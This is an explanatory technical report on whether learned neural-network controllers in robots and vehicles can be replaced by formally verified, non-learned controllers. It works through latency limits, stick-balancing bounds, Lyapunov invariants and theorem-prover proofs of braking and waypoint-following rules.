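# Replacing learned controllers with verified, non-learned controllers in robots and vehicles

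## Controllers, control loops and what it means to verify them

A controller is the part of a machine that turns measurements into commands. In a car it sets the steering, throttle and brake; in a walking robot it sets the torque at every joint, several hundred times a second. Engineers used to write all controllers as equations or programs, but in many robots and some vehicles the controller is now a neural network, a function with millions or billions of numerical parameters. Training adjusts these parameters until the machine behaves well on recorded or simulated experience. Nobody can tell from the parameters what the machine will do in a situation the training did not cover. If the machine can hurt people, this is a reason to ask whether a controller that engineers can prove safe could do the same job.

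*From bits to atoms* (2026), a survey of safety in AI systems with bodies, traces faults and bad decisions through the layers of such a system to the physical harm they cause. In *Embodied AI*, Perlo, Robey and Barez (2025) reviewed American, European and British policy and concluded that existing rules for industrial robots and autonomous vehicles do not cover everything that can go wrong.

Part of the industry is nevertheless moving away from provable controllers. *Introducing Helix 02*, which presents the humanoid maker Figure's control software, reports that a neural network with 10 million parameters now keeps the robot balanced, replacing 109,504 lines of hand-engineered C++. These are the company's own figures. It considers the change an advance and reports that the robot unloaded and reloaded a dishwasher in one four-minute run without help. Advocates of provable controllers therefore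 have to explain why a manufacturer should reverse a change it made deliberately.

### The closed loop

A car is driving at 20 metres per second (72 km/h) towards a stopped lorry. Its radar measures the distance to the lorry. An estimator combines this measurement with earlier ones into a state estimate, which here is a gap of 60 metres and a closing speed of 20 metres per second. A planner computes a trajectory that stops the car a few metres short of the lorry. The controller compares the planned speed with the estimated speed and computes a brake command. The brake, which is the actuator here, slows the car. The radar then measures again, and the cycle repeats.

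Control engineers call the car itself, with its mass, tyres and brakes, the plant. The plant, sensors, controller and actuators form a closed loop, because each command changes the measurements used to compute the next one. *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020) defines this loop formally, with a plant that evolves continuously in time and a controller that runs once in every period of length T and must finish before the period ends. Its example is a neural network for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones, with a period of one second. The plant in that example includes both the aircraft carrying the controller and the intruder aircraft. Similarly, if the lorry can move, its motion is part of the car's plant, even though the controller sends it no commands. Each command stays in force until the next one replaces it. At ten runs a second, the car travels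 two metres on each command, so delay limits both learned and non-learned controllers.

### Layers and their rates

Most machines split the work between several controllers that run at different speeds. *Towards a Theory of Control Architecture* (Matni, Ames and Doyle, 2024) gives the example of the Apollo missions, where guidance chose the trajectory, navigation estimated the craft's position and control applied the forces. In the paper's general scheme, a decision layer sets goals, a planning layer turns them into trajectories, and a feedback layer tracks the trajectories. Planning over a long horizon takes too long to stop a machine from falling over, so the feedback layer runs a control law simple enough to evaluate a thousand times a second. The upper layers use cameras and lidar, while the feedback layer uses gyroscopes.

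Two walking robots show typical control-loop rates. *Perceptive Locomotion through Nonlinear Model Predictive Control* (Grandia, Jenelten and colleagues, 2022) describes a stack of explicit control laws and optimisations for the four-legged robot ANYmal. The motor-level rate for the same robot comes from *Whole-Body Nonlinear Model Predictive Control Through Contacts for Quadrupeds* (2017). Figure's humanoids use neural networks at the corresponding levels, and the rate of the top layer comes from *Helix*, Figure's announcement of the first version.

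| Layer | Output | ANYmal | Figure's humanoids |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | terrain map (ANYmal); scene and task (Figure) | 20 Hz | 7–9 Hz |
| Planning | motion of the whole body | 100 Hz | 200 Hz |
| Tracking | joint commands that follow the plan | 400 Hz | 1,000 Hz |
| Motor control | torque and position of each joint | 2,500 Hz | – |

The lowest-level control loop can run as fast with a non-learned controller as with a learned one. In *A Hierarchical, Model-Based System for High-Performance Humanoid Soccer* (2025), the robot's model-based control for balancing and kicking also runs at 1,000 Hz.

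A proof about one layer usually depends on how the layer below behaves. In *Layered Multirate Control of Constrained Linear Systems* (2025), a simulated robot crosses a maze under a planner that runs once a second. If the tracking layer runs at 2 Hz or more, the robot stays within 0.23 length units of its plan, and the planner can keep that much distance from the walls. With a planner designed for perfect tracking, the robot could scrape a wall on a path that had been "proved" safe. A faster tracking layer reduces the margin needed but also narrows the planner's choice of commands.

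### Controllers without a network

The oldest in common use is PID control. It adds up three terms, proportional to the error, to the accumulated error and to the rate at which the error changes:

u = K_P·e + K_I·∫e dt + K_D·de/dt

For the car, e is the planned speed minus the actual speed. Matni and colleagues write that the most common real-time controller in robots is a simple linear law of this family, usually without the integral term. It works even though a robot's dynamics are far from linear, because it runs very fast and only has to correct small deviations from a plan.

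The designer of a linear quadratic regulator (LQR) uses a linear model of the plant to solve in advance for the gain matrix K that minimises a penalty on squared deviation and squared control effort. At run time the controller computes only u = −K·x, where x is the deviation of the state from its target. Geometric control suits bodies that rotate freely, such as drones. It computes the orientation error from rotation matrices instead of three angles, which describe orientation poorly near certain attitudes, so it stays usable through a flip.

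Model predictive control (MPC) does much more computation at run time because it solves an optimisation problem in every cycle. *Synthesis of Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning* (Reiter, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2025) describes a controller that takes the current state, uses a model of the plant to predict where each sequence of N future commands would lead, and finds the sequence that minimises an objective function while respecting all constraints. It applies the first command, discards the rest and solves the problem again from the new state. Designers can write a rule such as "never closer than two metres to the lorry" directly into the problem as a constraint. Sometimes the problem has no solution, and the solver returns no command. Practical versions therefore often replace hard constraints with heavy penalties for breaking them. These versions always return a command,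 but it may break a constraint when no sequence satisfies them all.

Rule sets are the simplest controllers. One such rule is to brake fully if the time to collision falls below a threshold. In robots, the rules often form a state machine that switches between separate controllers. Figure describes this sequence as "walk, stop, stabilize, reach, grasp, walk again" and criticises it as slow and brittle at the handovers. Figure sells an alternative, so it has an interest in making this criticism, but some robots do visibly pause before each grasp.

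### Controllers that are networks

Reinforcement learning (RL) fits a network by trial and error to maximise a reward, mostly in simulation because falls there do no damage. Figure trained its balancing network in more than 200,000 parallel simulated environments. The trained network is called a policy, and it is a fixed function from state to command. Computing a command takes one pass through the network, whereas MPC has to solve an optimisation problem. Imitation learning instead fits the network to demonstrations, often from people who steer the robot by remote control.

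An end-to-end driving network handles most of the control loop, turning camera images into driving actions or a trajectory. *Latency Analysis and Optimization of Alpamayo 1 via Efficient Trajectory Generation* (2026) examines NVIDIA's Alpamayo 1, which produces reasoning in words as well as steering and acceleration. Such networks are large and slow. The later Alpamayo 1.5 took 717 milliseconds per decision on a single workstation processor before *FlashDrive* (2026) reduced this to 151 milliseconds.

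Alpamayo is a vision-language-action model (VLA), a type of model that turns images and instructions into commands. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kadam and Parsa, 2026) explains that developers build a VLA by taking a model trained on web images and text and training it further on robot data. According to the survey, RT-2, the first VLA, makes 1 to 3 decisions a second, and the open model OpenVLA makes about 6. Newer models overcome this low rate by computing a chunk of several future actions at once. π0 computes a chunk in 73 milliseconds, which lets it control a robot at up to 50 Hz, though some of those actions are then based on a slightly old image.

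The plausible swaps between the two lists are between controllers in the same layer. For example, an MPC tracker could replace an RL policy, or a planner with explicit rules could replace a driving network. A PID loop can hold a motor at a given torque without a VLA, but it can't replace a VLA that acts on instructions such as "carry the bowls to the counter".

### Two senses of "learned"

People call a controller learned because of how it was found or because of what runs on the machine, and a controller can be learned in one sense but not the other. *Verisig* (Ivanov and Weimer, 2018) analyses a neural network that imitates a model predictive control (MPC) law. Engineers designed the original law, but the network issues the commands. Reiter and colleagues describe MPC whose plant model comes from measured data, or whose parameters are adjusted by reinforcement learning. These controllers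 run an optimisation with an explicit model, unless the model is itself a network.

In this report, a learned controller is one in which a neural network maps observations to commands at run time. A non-learned controller runs as an explicit law, rule set, program or optimisation with no network in it, however its parameters were chosen. A PID loop whose gains came from a reinforcement learning search is therefore non-learned, because it runs as a formula with three gains. The report classifies controllers by what runs because anyone who wants a proof has to analyse that.

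Many machines combine learned and non-learned controllers. In *HAF-VLA* (2026), a humanoid system, one large network plans for the whole body, sending leg and waist commands to RL policies and arm, hand and head commands to position-control interfaces. In *AppleVLM* (2026), a driving network outputs waypoints and an LQR converts them into steering, throttle and brake commands. A proof that this LQR tracks its waypoints would be useful, but it would not prevent a collision if the waypoints ran through a lorry.

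### Specification, assumption, proof and test

A specification is a precise statement of what the closed loop must always or never do. For the car, it might be that the gap d never reaches zero. Matni and colleagues write goals in temporal logic, a notation for statements about the order of events in time. For example, F(A ∧ F B) means "eventually reach A, and then eventually reach B".

Satisfying the specification now is not the same as being safe. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2022), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, imagine a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles an hour. It has not hit the wall, and it is certain to. Their safe set contains only states from which the loop, under a given controller, satisfies the constraint for ever. If the brakes can slow the car at a rate a, it needs v²/(2a) to stop from speed v, so the safe states under full braking are those with

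d > v²/(2a).

At 20 metres per second and a = 8 m/s², v²/(2a) is 25 metres. While the car brakes, d and v²/(2a) both shrink at the rate v, so their difference stays constant and equals the remaining gap when v reaches zero. A controller that brakes fully just before the gap falls to 25 metres is therefore verified, meaning that a mathematical proof shows it meets the specification under stated assumptions.

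The guarantee depends on the proof's assumptions that the brakes deliver 8 m/s², the estimates of d and v are exact, the command acts at once and the lorry does not reverse. On a wet road that allows only 4 m/s², the same controller starts braking at the same 25 metres and hits the lorry at about 14 metres per second, although the algebra is still right. A proof of safety therefore concerns the closed loop of controller and plant. Hobbs and colleagues state formally that the safe set is undefined without a controller, and that a guarantee no longer holds once the real plant differs enough from its model.

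Proofs about networks have the same limitation. A proof can show that a network outputs "brake" whenever the gap is below 25 metres, but this covers only the network's inputs and outputs, not whether 25 metres is enough. Ivanov and Weimer built their method because tools for checking such input-output properties could not handle the nonlinear physics of the plant. *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (2024) notes that verifying the closed loop is often harder. One way to do it is to calculate how the network and the physics behave together over many cycles. Explicit control laws make that calculation easier, which is most of their appeal, but they need the same model of the tyres. Even the guarantees of MPC hold only relative to the model inside it.

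Tests on a real vehicle need no model of its tyres, but they cover only some of the situations it will meet. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an autonomous vehicle that drives a million miles without intervention, from which one may conclude that it probably fails less than once in a million miles. "Probably" overstates the evidence, because a vehicle with exactly that failure rate would complete a million miles without a failure about 37 per cent of the time. Commercial aviation has a much stricter threshold, which Hobbs and colleagues give as one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. Showing that rate at 95 per cent confidence by testing alone would take about three billion hours without a failure. Test results can also become outdated. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that human drivers may become more aggressive around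 autonomous cars once they are used to them, which would also invalidate a proof that assumed polite drivers. In practice, a proof needs to be accompanied by tests that check whether the brakes and the road match its assumptions.

### The possible responses

The most direct way to get a guarantee for a control loop that contains a neural network is to replace the network with a non-learned controller and prove that controller safe. If the network performs too well to give up, one can try to verify the network itself, or extract from it a smaller program, such as a decision tree, that behaves nearly the same and is easier to analyse. A language model can also write the controller as ordinary code, so that no network runs on the machine. Alternatively, the unverified network can stay in the loop with a safety filter that corrects its dangerous commands, or with a trusted switch that hands control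 to a simple backup controller (the Simplex architecture).

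## How delay limits any controller, learned or not

The car that brakes fully just before the gap falls to 25 metres is safe only if the brakes engage at once. If half a second passes before they engage, the car covers another 10 metres, starts braking 15 metres from the lorry and hits it at about 13 metres per second, even though the control law and the brakes are unchanged. To restore the guarantee, the designer has to add the distance travelled during the delay to the safe gap, making it 35 metres.

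Latency is the time between a physical event and the actuator's response to it. Every controller has some latency, whether a neural network or a formula computes the command.

### Where the time goes

Latency builds up in five stages:

- **Exposure.** The sensor needs time to gather light or echoes. An event that just misses one frame also has to wait for the next, which takes up to 33 milliseconds with a camera that records 30 frames a second.
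- **Transfer.** The data travel from the sensor to the computer.
- **Computation.** Software turns the data into a command.
- **Communication.** The command travels to the motor electronics, sometimes over a network from a separate server.
- **Actuator response.** Brakes have to build up pressure, and a quadrotor has to tilt before it can accelerate sideways.

*RADAR Perception for Dynamic Obstacle Avoidance onboard small-scale Quadrotor UAVs* (Mandaokar and Rinner, 2026) reports timings for a two-kilogram drone that dodges thrown balls with no neural network in its control loop. Its radar transmits for 6.6 milliseconds of every 10-millisecond frame and spends the rest detecting reflections. The link to the computer can carry only 3.1 kilobytes per frame, so the radar sends only a list of detected points. The computer, a Raspberry Pi, takes about 14 milliseconds to process each frame.

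Even so, in the indoor flights a median of 75 milliseconds passed between the first detection of a ball and the command to dodge. Most of that was decision time, because the software often tracked the ball over several frames before triggering the manoeuvre. Moving 0.8 metres out of the way takes another 0.33 seconds. A faster processor would shorten little besides the 14 milliseconds.

### The speed limit

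A vehicle at speed v travels a distance vτ during a latency τ and then v²/(2b) while it brakes at a rate b. It can stop in time only if both distances fit within the range D at which it detects an obstacle:

vτ + v²/(2b) ≤ D

Solving for v gives the highest safe speed:

v = √(b²τ² + 2bD) − bτ

The table applies this to a car that detects obstacles at 80 metres and a drone that detects them at 3 metres. Both brake at 6 m/s², so only the detection range differs.

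| Latency | Car, D = 80 m | Drone, D = 3 m |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.0 m/s | 6.0 m/s |
| 0.1 s | 30.4 m/s (2% lower) | 5.4 m/s (10% lower) |
| 1 s | 25.6 m/s (18% lower) | 2.5 m/s (59% lower) |

The loss depends on how the latency compares with the time the vehicle would need to stop from its undelayed top speed. Stopping would take the car 5.2 seconds and the drone one second, so a tenth of a second of latency matters far more for the drone.

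A drone can also swerve. *How Fast Is Too Fast?* (2019) analyses a robot that wants to reach its destination as quickly as possible and therefore keeps its forward speed while it dodges static obstacles. Mandaokar and Rinner restate the resulting limit as

v = R / (τ + 2√(r/a))

where R is the detection range, r the sideways distance the drone has to move and a its sideways acceleration. The term 2√(r/a) is the time it takes to accelerate sideways and come to a sideways stop.

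The 2019 analysis compared ordinary cameras with event cameras, which report changes in brightness at each pixel as they happen instead of recording whole frames. With R = 2 metres, r = 0.8 metres and a = 10 m/s², the manoeuvre takes 0.57 seconds. A single ordinary camera with a latency of 26 milliseconds limits the speed to 3.38 metres per second, and an event camera with a latency of 7 milliseconds limits it to 3.49. Cutting the sensor's latency by almost three quarters therefore raises the speed limit by only 3 per cent. The driving model Alpamayo 1.5 took 717 milliseconds per decision before its speed-up, and a latency that long would reduce the limit to 1.6 metres per second.

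For obstacles that move, Mandaokar and Rinner derive a stricter condition, because the drone has to be clear before the obstacle arrives:

drone speed ≤ (R − r) / (τ + √(2r/a)) − obstacle speed

With the drone's median indoor latency and its acceleration of 15 m/s², each extra metre of detection range lets it dodge objects approaching about 2.5 metres per second faster. Mandaokar and Rinner conclude that range matters more than latency. They calculate that an event camera's latency advantage of about 10 milliseconds amounts to only 0.15 metres at their highest closing speed. When the drone hovered outdoors, their radar triggered dodges at 8 to 9.5 metres on average, compared with about 3 metres for a published event-camera system.

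This comparison favours the radar somewhat. The radar researchers did not fly an event camera, and indoors, where the balls came from only 5 metres away, the radar also triggered at about 3 to 4 metres. Their recordings show that slower sensing can matter a good deal at short range. When they replayed 300 throws using only every third radar frame, the number of balls detected early enough for a guaranteed dodge fell from 283 to 183. For the tennis ball, the smallest of the three, the number fell from 90 to 36 out of 100.

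The drone dodged the ball in all 59 of its test manoeuvres. In the outdoor forward flights, however, the ball was far enough away when the manoeuvre was triggered to guarantee a miss in only 8 of 15 cases. The required distance assumes a head-on approach and no braking, so a drone can sometimes dodge from closer. A verified controller could not rely on those unguaranteed escapes and would have to fly more slowly or detect obstacles from further away. The proof would also need a detection range that the sensor always achieves, which is harder to establish than an average.

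### Explicit pipelines can be slower than networks

A controller without a neural network can be slower than one with a network. *Learning High-Speed Flight in the Wild* (Loquercio, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2021) compares a network that turns depth images into short flight paths with FastPlanner, a conventional system that builds a map and plans a path through it. On the same desktop processor, FastPlanner took 65.2 milliseconds per frame, including 49.2 to update its map, while the network's pipeline took 10.3. FastPlanner could also need two or three observations before an obstacle appeared in its map.

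In a simulated test, a drone had to dodge a pole from 6 metres away using realistic, noisy depth images. FastPlanner failed at 5 metres per second and above, while the drone with the network had no failures up to 7 metres per second. Latency explains only part of the difference. FastPlanner often commanded the drone to stop, which led to crashes at high speed, and its developers had demonstrated it only up to 3 metres per second. In the learned system, a non-learned model predictive controller tracked the path that the network chose.

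### Plants that fall over

A car that receives no new command for a tenth of a second keeps rolling in roughly the same direction, but a stick balanced on a palm starts to fall if the hand doesn't correct it. Control engineers describe an unstable system like the stick by its unstable pole p, the rate at which a small deviation grows if nothing corrects it. After a time t, the deviation is about e^(pt) times as large.

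*Understanding Robust Control Theory Via Stick Balancing* (Leong and Doyle, 2016) uses this example to derive a limit that applies to every controller. If the stick is light compared with the arm, p ≈ √(g/l), where g is the acceleration due to gravity and l is two thirds of the real stick's length, because the model concentrates the mass at one point.

The person balancing the stick sees its position with some error, and the feedback loop turns this error into real movement. The peak gain is the largest factor by which the loop amplifies a regularly oscillating error, taken over all frequencies. With a latency τ,

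peak gain ≥ e^(pτ)

The proof takes three steps:

1. Let T(s) be the gain from measurement error to the stick's position, as a function of the complex frequency s. At s = p the plant's own response is infinite, and any controller that stabilises the stick makes T(p) exactly 1.
2. The delay contributes a factor e^(−τs) to T. At s = p this factor is e^(−pτ), which is less than 1, so the rest of T must equal e^(pτ) there to make up for it.
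3. A delay shifts an oscillation in time without changing its size, so removing that factor leaves the peak of T unchanged. A theorem of complex analysis, the maximum modulus principle, rules out a value at p larger than the peak over ordinary frequencies. The peak must therefore be at least e^(pτ).

Leong and Doyle give 0.3 seconds as a typical human latency. With that delay, the bound is 2.6 for l = 1 metre, where p is about 3.1 per second, and 6.5 for l = 0.25 metres, where p is about 6.3 per second. The shorter stick is harder to balance, as anyone can check with an extendable pointer. At the worst frequency, a one-centimetre error in seeing it becomes at least 6.5 centimetres of movement.

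Better tuning cannot remove this amplification. Reducing the gain in one range of frequencies raises it elsewhere, which engineers call the waterbed effect. Leong and Doyle link this effect to the sway of one or two cycles a second seen in experiments on people balancing sticks.

Their derivation assumes a linear controller, and a neural network is not linear. Xu, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *How Are Learned Perception-Based Controllers Impacted by the Limits of Robust Control?*, point out that comparable bounds exist for nonlinear controllers of linear plants. A stick close to upright is nearly a linear plant, so replacing the linear controller with a network does not avoid the limit.

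Leong and Doyle also suggest a demonstration of the effect of latency. If you hold your head still and shake your hand in front of your eyes, the hand looks blurred. If you hold your hand still and shake your head at the same rate, the hand looks much sharper. The eye muscles are the same in both cases, but they rely on slow visual feedback when the hand moves and on a fast reflex driven by the inner ear when the head moves.

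Walking robots likewise balance with their gyroscopes rather than their cameras. At a latency of 717 milliseconds, the bound would be about 9 for the long stick and 89 for the short one, so a model that slow would be a poor choice for balancing either one.

### Which part of the stick the controller watches

The bound e^(pτ) applies to someone who watches the stick at height l or above. Watching a lower point makes the task harder, because at some frequencies that point hardly moves while the stick swings around it. If the watched point is at height l₀ < l, the bound becomes

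peak gain ≥ e^(pτ) · |(p + q)/(p − q)|, with q = √(g/(l − l₀))

As l₀ falls, q approaches p and the second factor grows without limit. The bound is about 36 for a person watching a point 25 centimetres up the one-metre stick, compared with 6.5 for a person watching the top of the 25-centimetre stick. Although both points are at the same height above the hand, the long stick is now much harder to balance than the short one.

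Xu and colleagues tested whether this limit also affects controllers built from data. In a simulator, they balanced a one-metre pole on a cart and varied how much of its upper part was hidden, so that the highest visible point was 1.0, 0.9, 0.8 or 0.7 metres along the pole. One controller was a neural network trained by RL. The other was an H∞ controller, an explicit linear law designed to keep the worst-case gain small. They computed it from a model fitted to recorded motion. Each controller received either the exact position of the visible point or an estimate that a separate network made from depth or colour images. The table gives the percentage of trials in which the pole stayed up for the full ten seconds.

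| Visible point | RL, exact | RL, depth | RL, colour | H∞, exact | H∞, depth | H∞, colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 m | 100 | 100 | 58 | 76 | 66 | 35 |
| 0.9 m | 100 | 99 | 1 | 57 | 41 | 31 |
| 0.8 m | 100 | 69 | 0 | 26 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.7 m | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The estimates from colour images were wrong by only about 0.25 per cent of the position's range, but this error reduced the RL controller's success from 100 per cent to 1 per cent at 0.9 metres. The controller also took longer to train when less of the pole was visible.

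The H∞ controller usually did worse because it could recover only from small initial tilts. Xu and colleagues think a slightly richer model could improve this. Both controllers failed in every trial at 0.7 metres even with exact measurements, so amplified camera noise cannot be the only cause of those failures. The experiment varied what the controllers could observe but not the latency, so it supports the part of the bound that depends on the watched point and does not test e^(pτ).

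### Vision-language-action models and action chunks

A robot that receives commands at 50 Hz needs a new one every 20 milliseconds. *Real-Time Robot Execution with Masked Action Chunking* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the VLA π0 takes 76 milliseconds to compute its actions on an RTX 4090, a powerful graphics card. Preparing the images and sending data over a network take additional time. Even at 30 Hz, which allows 33 milliseconds per command, π0 and the faster version of Alpamayo 1.5, which takes 151 milliseconds, would be too slow to compute each command separately.

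Computing actions in chunks gets around this. The robot executes some of the actions in a chunk, discards the rest and requests a new chunk. In the simplest arrangement, synchronous inference, it finishes those actions before sending the next image to the model. A robot that executes 25 actions at 50 Hz moves for half a second, stands still for at least 76 milliseconds and then moves again.

Asynchronous inference removes the pause. The robot requests the next chunk early and continues with the old one while the model computes. By the time π0's new chunk arrives, the robot has executed about three more of the old actions, and the image behind the new chunk is out of date. Wang and colleagues describe two resulting problems:

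- **Jumps between chunks.** The old chunk may lead around a cup on the left and the new one around it on the right. Either path would work, but switching halfway produces a jerk.
- **Mismatch within a chunk.** The model planned a complete sequence from its latest image, but the first few actions the robot actually performs come from the previous plan.

To fix this, Wang and colleagues mask a random number of actions at the start of each chunk during training, so the model learns to produce useful later actions whatever the delay. At run time, the model also uses the previously planned actions as its starting point. They report smoother movement and higher success rates in 12 simulated tasks and three real settings, with no extra inference time.

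All of this keeps the robot moving smoothly but does little to speed up its response to something new. In *FASTER*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026) calculated the reaction time to a sudden event, such as a cup slipping from the gripper. If the cup slips just before the robot sends an image, the response comes after one inference. If it slips just afterwards, the model cannot account for it until the next image. The table applies their formulas to π0 at 50 Hz, leaving out sensor and actuator delays.

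| Inference | Actions executed per chunk | Shortest reaction | Average | Longest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synchronous | 25 | 76 ms | 364 ms | 652 ms |
| Asynchronous | 25 | 76 ms | 326 ms | 576 ms |
| Synchronous | 4 | 76 ms | 154 ms | 232 ms |
| Asynchronous | 4 | 76 ms | 116 ms | 156 ms |

The robot can never react in less time than one inference takes. Switching from synchronous to asynchronous inference cuts the average reaction time by half an inference time, which is 38 milliseconds here. Executing fewer actions from each chunk cuts it more, but asynchronous π0 must execute at least four, because with fewer the robot would run out of actions before the next chunk arrived.

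A safety proof has to use the longest reaction time. For the drone with a range of 3 metres, changing one software setting, the number of actions per chunk, from four to 25 would lower the speed limit from 5.1 to 3.5 metres per second with the same network and graphics card.

To react faster than this, the robot must receive its first action sooner. π0 and similar models start from random numbers and refine the whole chunk, typically in ten steps, before the robot receives anything. Lu and colleagues found that the earliest actions in a chunk settle after only a few steps. Their method finishes the first action in one step and sends it to the robot while the model continues to refine the others. The total delay shrinks less than tenfold because the model must still process the image first, but it was short enough for them to demonstrate table tennis.

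### The same controller on another computer

Inference time depends on the computer as well as the network. Loquercio and colleagues' flight network took 2.4 milliseconds on a desktop graphics card, 10.1 on a desktop processor and 38.9 on the drone's onboard computer. At 10 metres per second, the drone travels 2.4 centimetres during one computation on the graphics card and 39 centimetres during one on the onboard computer.

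The same applies to a model predictive controller or any other explicit program. Because τ appears in both the speed limit and the bound e^(pτ), running the same controller on slower hardware changes the control system. Engineers have to state the latency assumed in a proof and justify it with a worst-case execution time, an upper bound on how long the code can take on that hardware. If they move a verified controller to a cheaper processor, they have to check the proof again, even if the code hasn't changed.

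## How a non-learned controller is proved safe

A machine can start from infinitely many states and run for an unlimited time, so nobody can prove it safe by checking its runs one by one. Control engineers instead use an invariant set, a set of states that the closed loop never leaves once it is inside. A set is invariant if every control cycle that begins in it also ends in it. If the set also contains no collisions, a machine that starts in it never collides, but such a set is hard to find.

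### A function that only decreases

For a linear quadratic regulator (LQR), the design calculation supplies the set at no extra cost. Take the stick balanced on a palm, reduced to a single number x for how far it leans, and suppose that the lean changes at the rate

dx/dt = 3x + u

where u is the correction. Without a correction, the lean grows twentyfold in a second. If the designer penalises 16x² + u² at every moment, the LQR calculation returns the law u = −8x, and the loop becomes dx/dt = −5x.

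Let V(x) = 8x², the total penalty the loop will accumulate starting from x. V falls by 80x² per second, so it decreases whenever x is not 0, and the lean must shrink to zero. Engineers call a function that decreases along every trajectory in this way a Lyapunov function, and they can use it to prove stability without solving the equations of motion. With n state variables, V becomes xᵀPx, where P is a matrix that the LQR calculation already produces. That calculation takes roughly n³ arithmetic operations, so it is practical even with a hundred state variables.

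The states where V is below a chosen value form an invariant set, and that value can be chosen to keep the controller within physical limits. Suppose the hand can only deliver corrections between −4 and 4. The law u = −8x respects this limit as long as the lean is at most 0.5 in either direction, and because the lean only shrinks, a loop that starts in this range stays in it. The proof doesn't cover larger leans, although a controller that applied the full correction of 4 beyond 0.5 would recover from any lean below 4/3. No controller could recover from a lean above 4/3. Hobbs and colleagues call the largest set of allowed states that some controller can keep invariant the viability kernel. The simple proof here covers less than half of that kernel, so a correct proof can leave out many states that the machine could handle safely.

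The argument also assumes that the correction changes continuously. If a computer instead updates u every T seconds and holds it constant in between, the lean changes by a factor of 8/3 − (5/3)e^(3T) in each period. At T = 0.1 seconds this factor is 0.42, and the stick settles. At T = 0.3 seconds it is −1.43, so the stick swings further to the other side each time. With this gain, the stick no longer settles once T reaches about 0.26 seconds.

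### A car that decides every T seconds

An LQR always applies one formula. Many other controllers make discrete decisions while the plant moves continuously. Engineers call this combination a hybrid system. In *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* (2016), Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues proved a safety rule for such a system. In the simplest case, a car drives straight towards a stationary obstacle at distance d. At least once every T seconds, its controller chooses to accelerate at rate a or brake at rate b.

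Let m = d − v²/(2b) be the margin, the distance that would remain if the car braked fully from now on. The aim is to show that m never becomes negative.

1. While the car brakes, m stays constant, as it did for the car braking behind the lorry.
2. While the car accelerates, d shrinks at the rate v and the braking distance grows at the rate va/b. Each metre travelled therefore costs 1 + a/b metres of margin.
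3. In T seconds of acceleration, the car travels vT + aT²/2. It can afford this only if the margin is at least (a/b + 1)(aT²/2 + vT) when it decides.

Written out, the car may accelerate only if

d ≥ v²/(2b) + (a/b + 1)(aT²/2 + vT)

and must otherwise brake. Either way the margin is still at least zero when the next decision comes, and at every moment before it. The same reasoning then applies to the next cycle, and so on without end. Since v²/(2b) is never negative, a margin of at least zero means that d is at least zero too. Mitsch and colleagues use > instead of ≥, which also rules out stopping with the bumper touching the obstacle.

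A car travelling at 10 m/s with a maximum acceleration of a = 2 m/s² and braking of b = 5 m/s² needs 10 metres to stop. If the controller decides every 0.1 seconds, the car needs a gap of 11.4 metres before it may accelerate. The gap rises to 17.35 metres if the controller decides every 0.5 seconds, so the safety theorem has to include the hardware's control period.

Mitsch and colleagues count sensor and actuator delays as part of T, so a car whose controller runs every 0.1 seconds and whose commands take 0.4 seconds to reach the brakes also needs 17.35 metres. The theorem could not be proved without an upper bound on the time between runs, because the controller might never run again.

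If the obstacle can move at speeds up to V, the gap must also include the distance it covers before the car stops. With T = 0.1 seconds, the car may need 2.14 seconds to stop, so a pedestrian walking towards it at 2 m/s adds 4.3 metres. This version guarantees only what Mitsch and colleagues call passive safety, meaning the car is standing still if contact happens. A passively safe car may stop right in front of a cyclist who has no room to brake. Their stricter rule, passive friendly safety, adds the obstacle's reaction and braking distance to the gap. People have to choose one of these meanings of "safe" before a proof can begin.

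The full theorem covers robots that drive along curves in a plane. It defines distance as the larger of the sideways and forwards offsets, to keep the arithmetic manageable. As a result, a robot can keep up to 41 per cent more distance than necessary from an obstacle on the diagonal.

### Letting a computer check the argument

Arguments like the one about the car are easy to get wrong once steering, speed limits and tolerances come in. Mitsch and colleagues therefore wrote theirs in differential dynamic logic, a formal language in which a program can contain differential equations. The car becomes a loop, (ctrl; plant)\*, where the star means "repeat any number of times". The ctrl part is the choice between braking and, if the condition holds, accelerating. The plant part lets the car move according to d′ = −v and v′ = a or −b for at most T seconds. The safety claim is then

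assumptions → [(ctrl; plant)\*] d ≥ 0

The square brackets mean "after every possible run", and angle brackets mean "after at least one run". Engineers use angle brackets to state that a robot can still reach its goal. Without such a claim, a robot that never moves would pass verification.

The program allows the controller to accelerate whenever the condition holds but does not require it to. The proof therefore covers a family of controllers, from cautious to aggressive. It also uses symbols for a, b and T instead of specific numbers, so it holds for every car that the model fits.

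To check the claim, a person proposes an invariant, here m ≥ 0. A theorem prover called KeYmaera X (Mitsch and colleagues used its predecessor, KeYmaera) then requires a proof that the invariant holds at the start, that it implies safety and that one pass through the loop preserves it. For the continuous motion, the prover compares rates of change, as in the argument about the margin, without solving the differential equations. An algebraic procedure can decide the inequalities that remain. Kopylov, Mitsch and colleagues report in *Formally Verified Safety Net for Waypoint Navigation Neural Network Controllers* that only a core of about 2,000 lines of code has to be correct for the proofs to be trustworthy, and that other researchers have formally verified that core.

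### Following waypoints

In *A Formal Safety Net for Waypoint Following in Ground Robots*, Bohrer, Tan and colleagues (2019) used KeYmaera X to prove properties of a robot that drives forwards along lines and arcs from one waypoint to the next. They proved that the robot stays in a band around the planned path and that its speed is within prescribed limits whenever it is within a tolerance ε of the waypoint. They also proved that, however long the robot has been driving, it can still reach the waypoint at a permitted speed, provided it is moving and has not already passed the waypoint.

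The proof assumes perfect sensing, a known maximum control period and a planner that never puts a waypoint somewhere dangerous. It does not cover collisions directly. The researchers had to supply the invariants and step in 279 times during the safety proof and 589 times during the proof that the robot can reach its goal, mostly to simplify formulas for the prover. The software carried out about 54,000 steps for the first proof and 226,000 for the second. It can now repeat both in under two minutes, so finding the proofs took much more work than checking them does.

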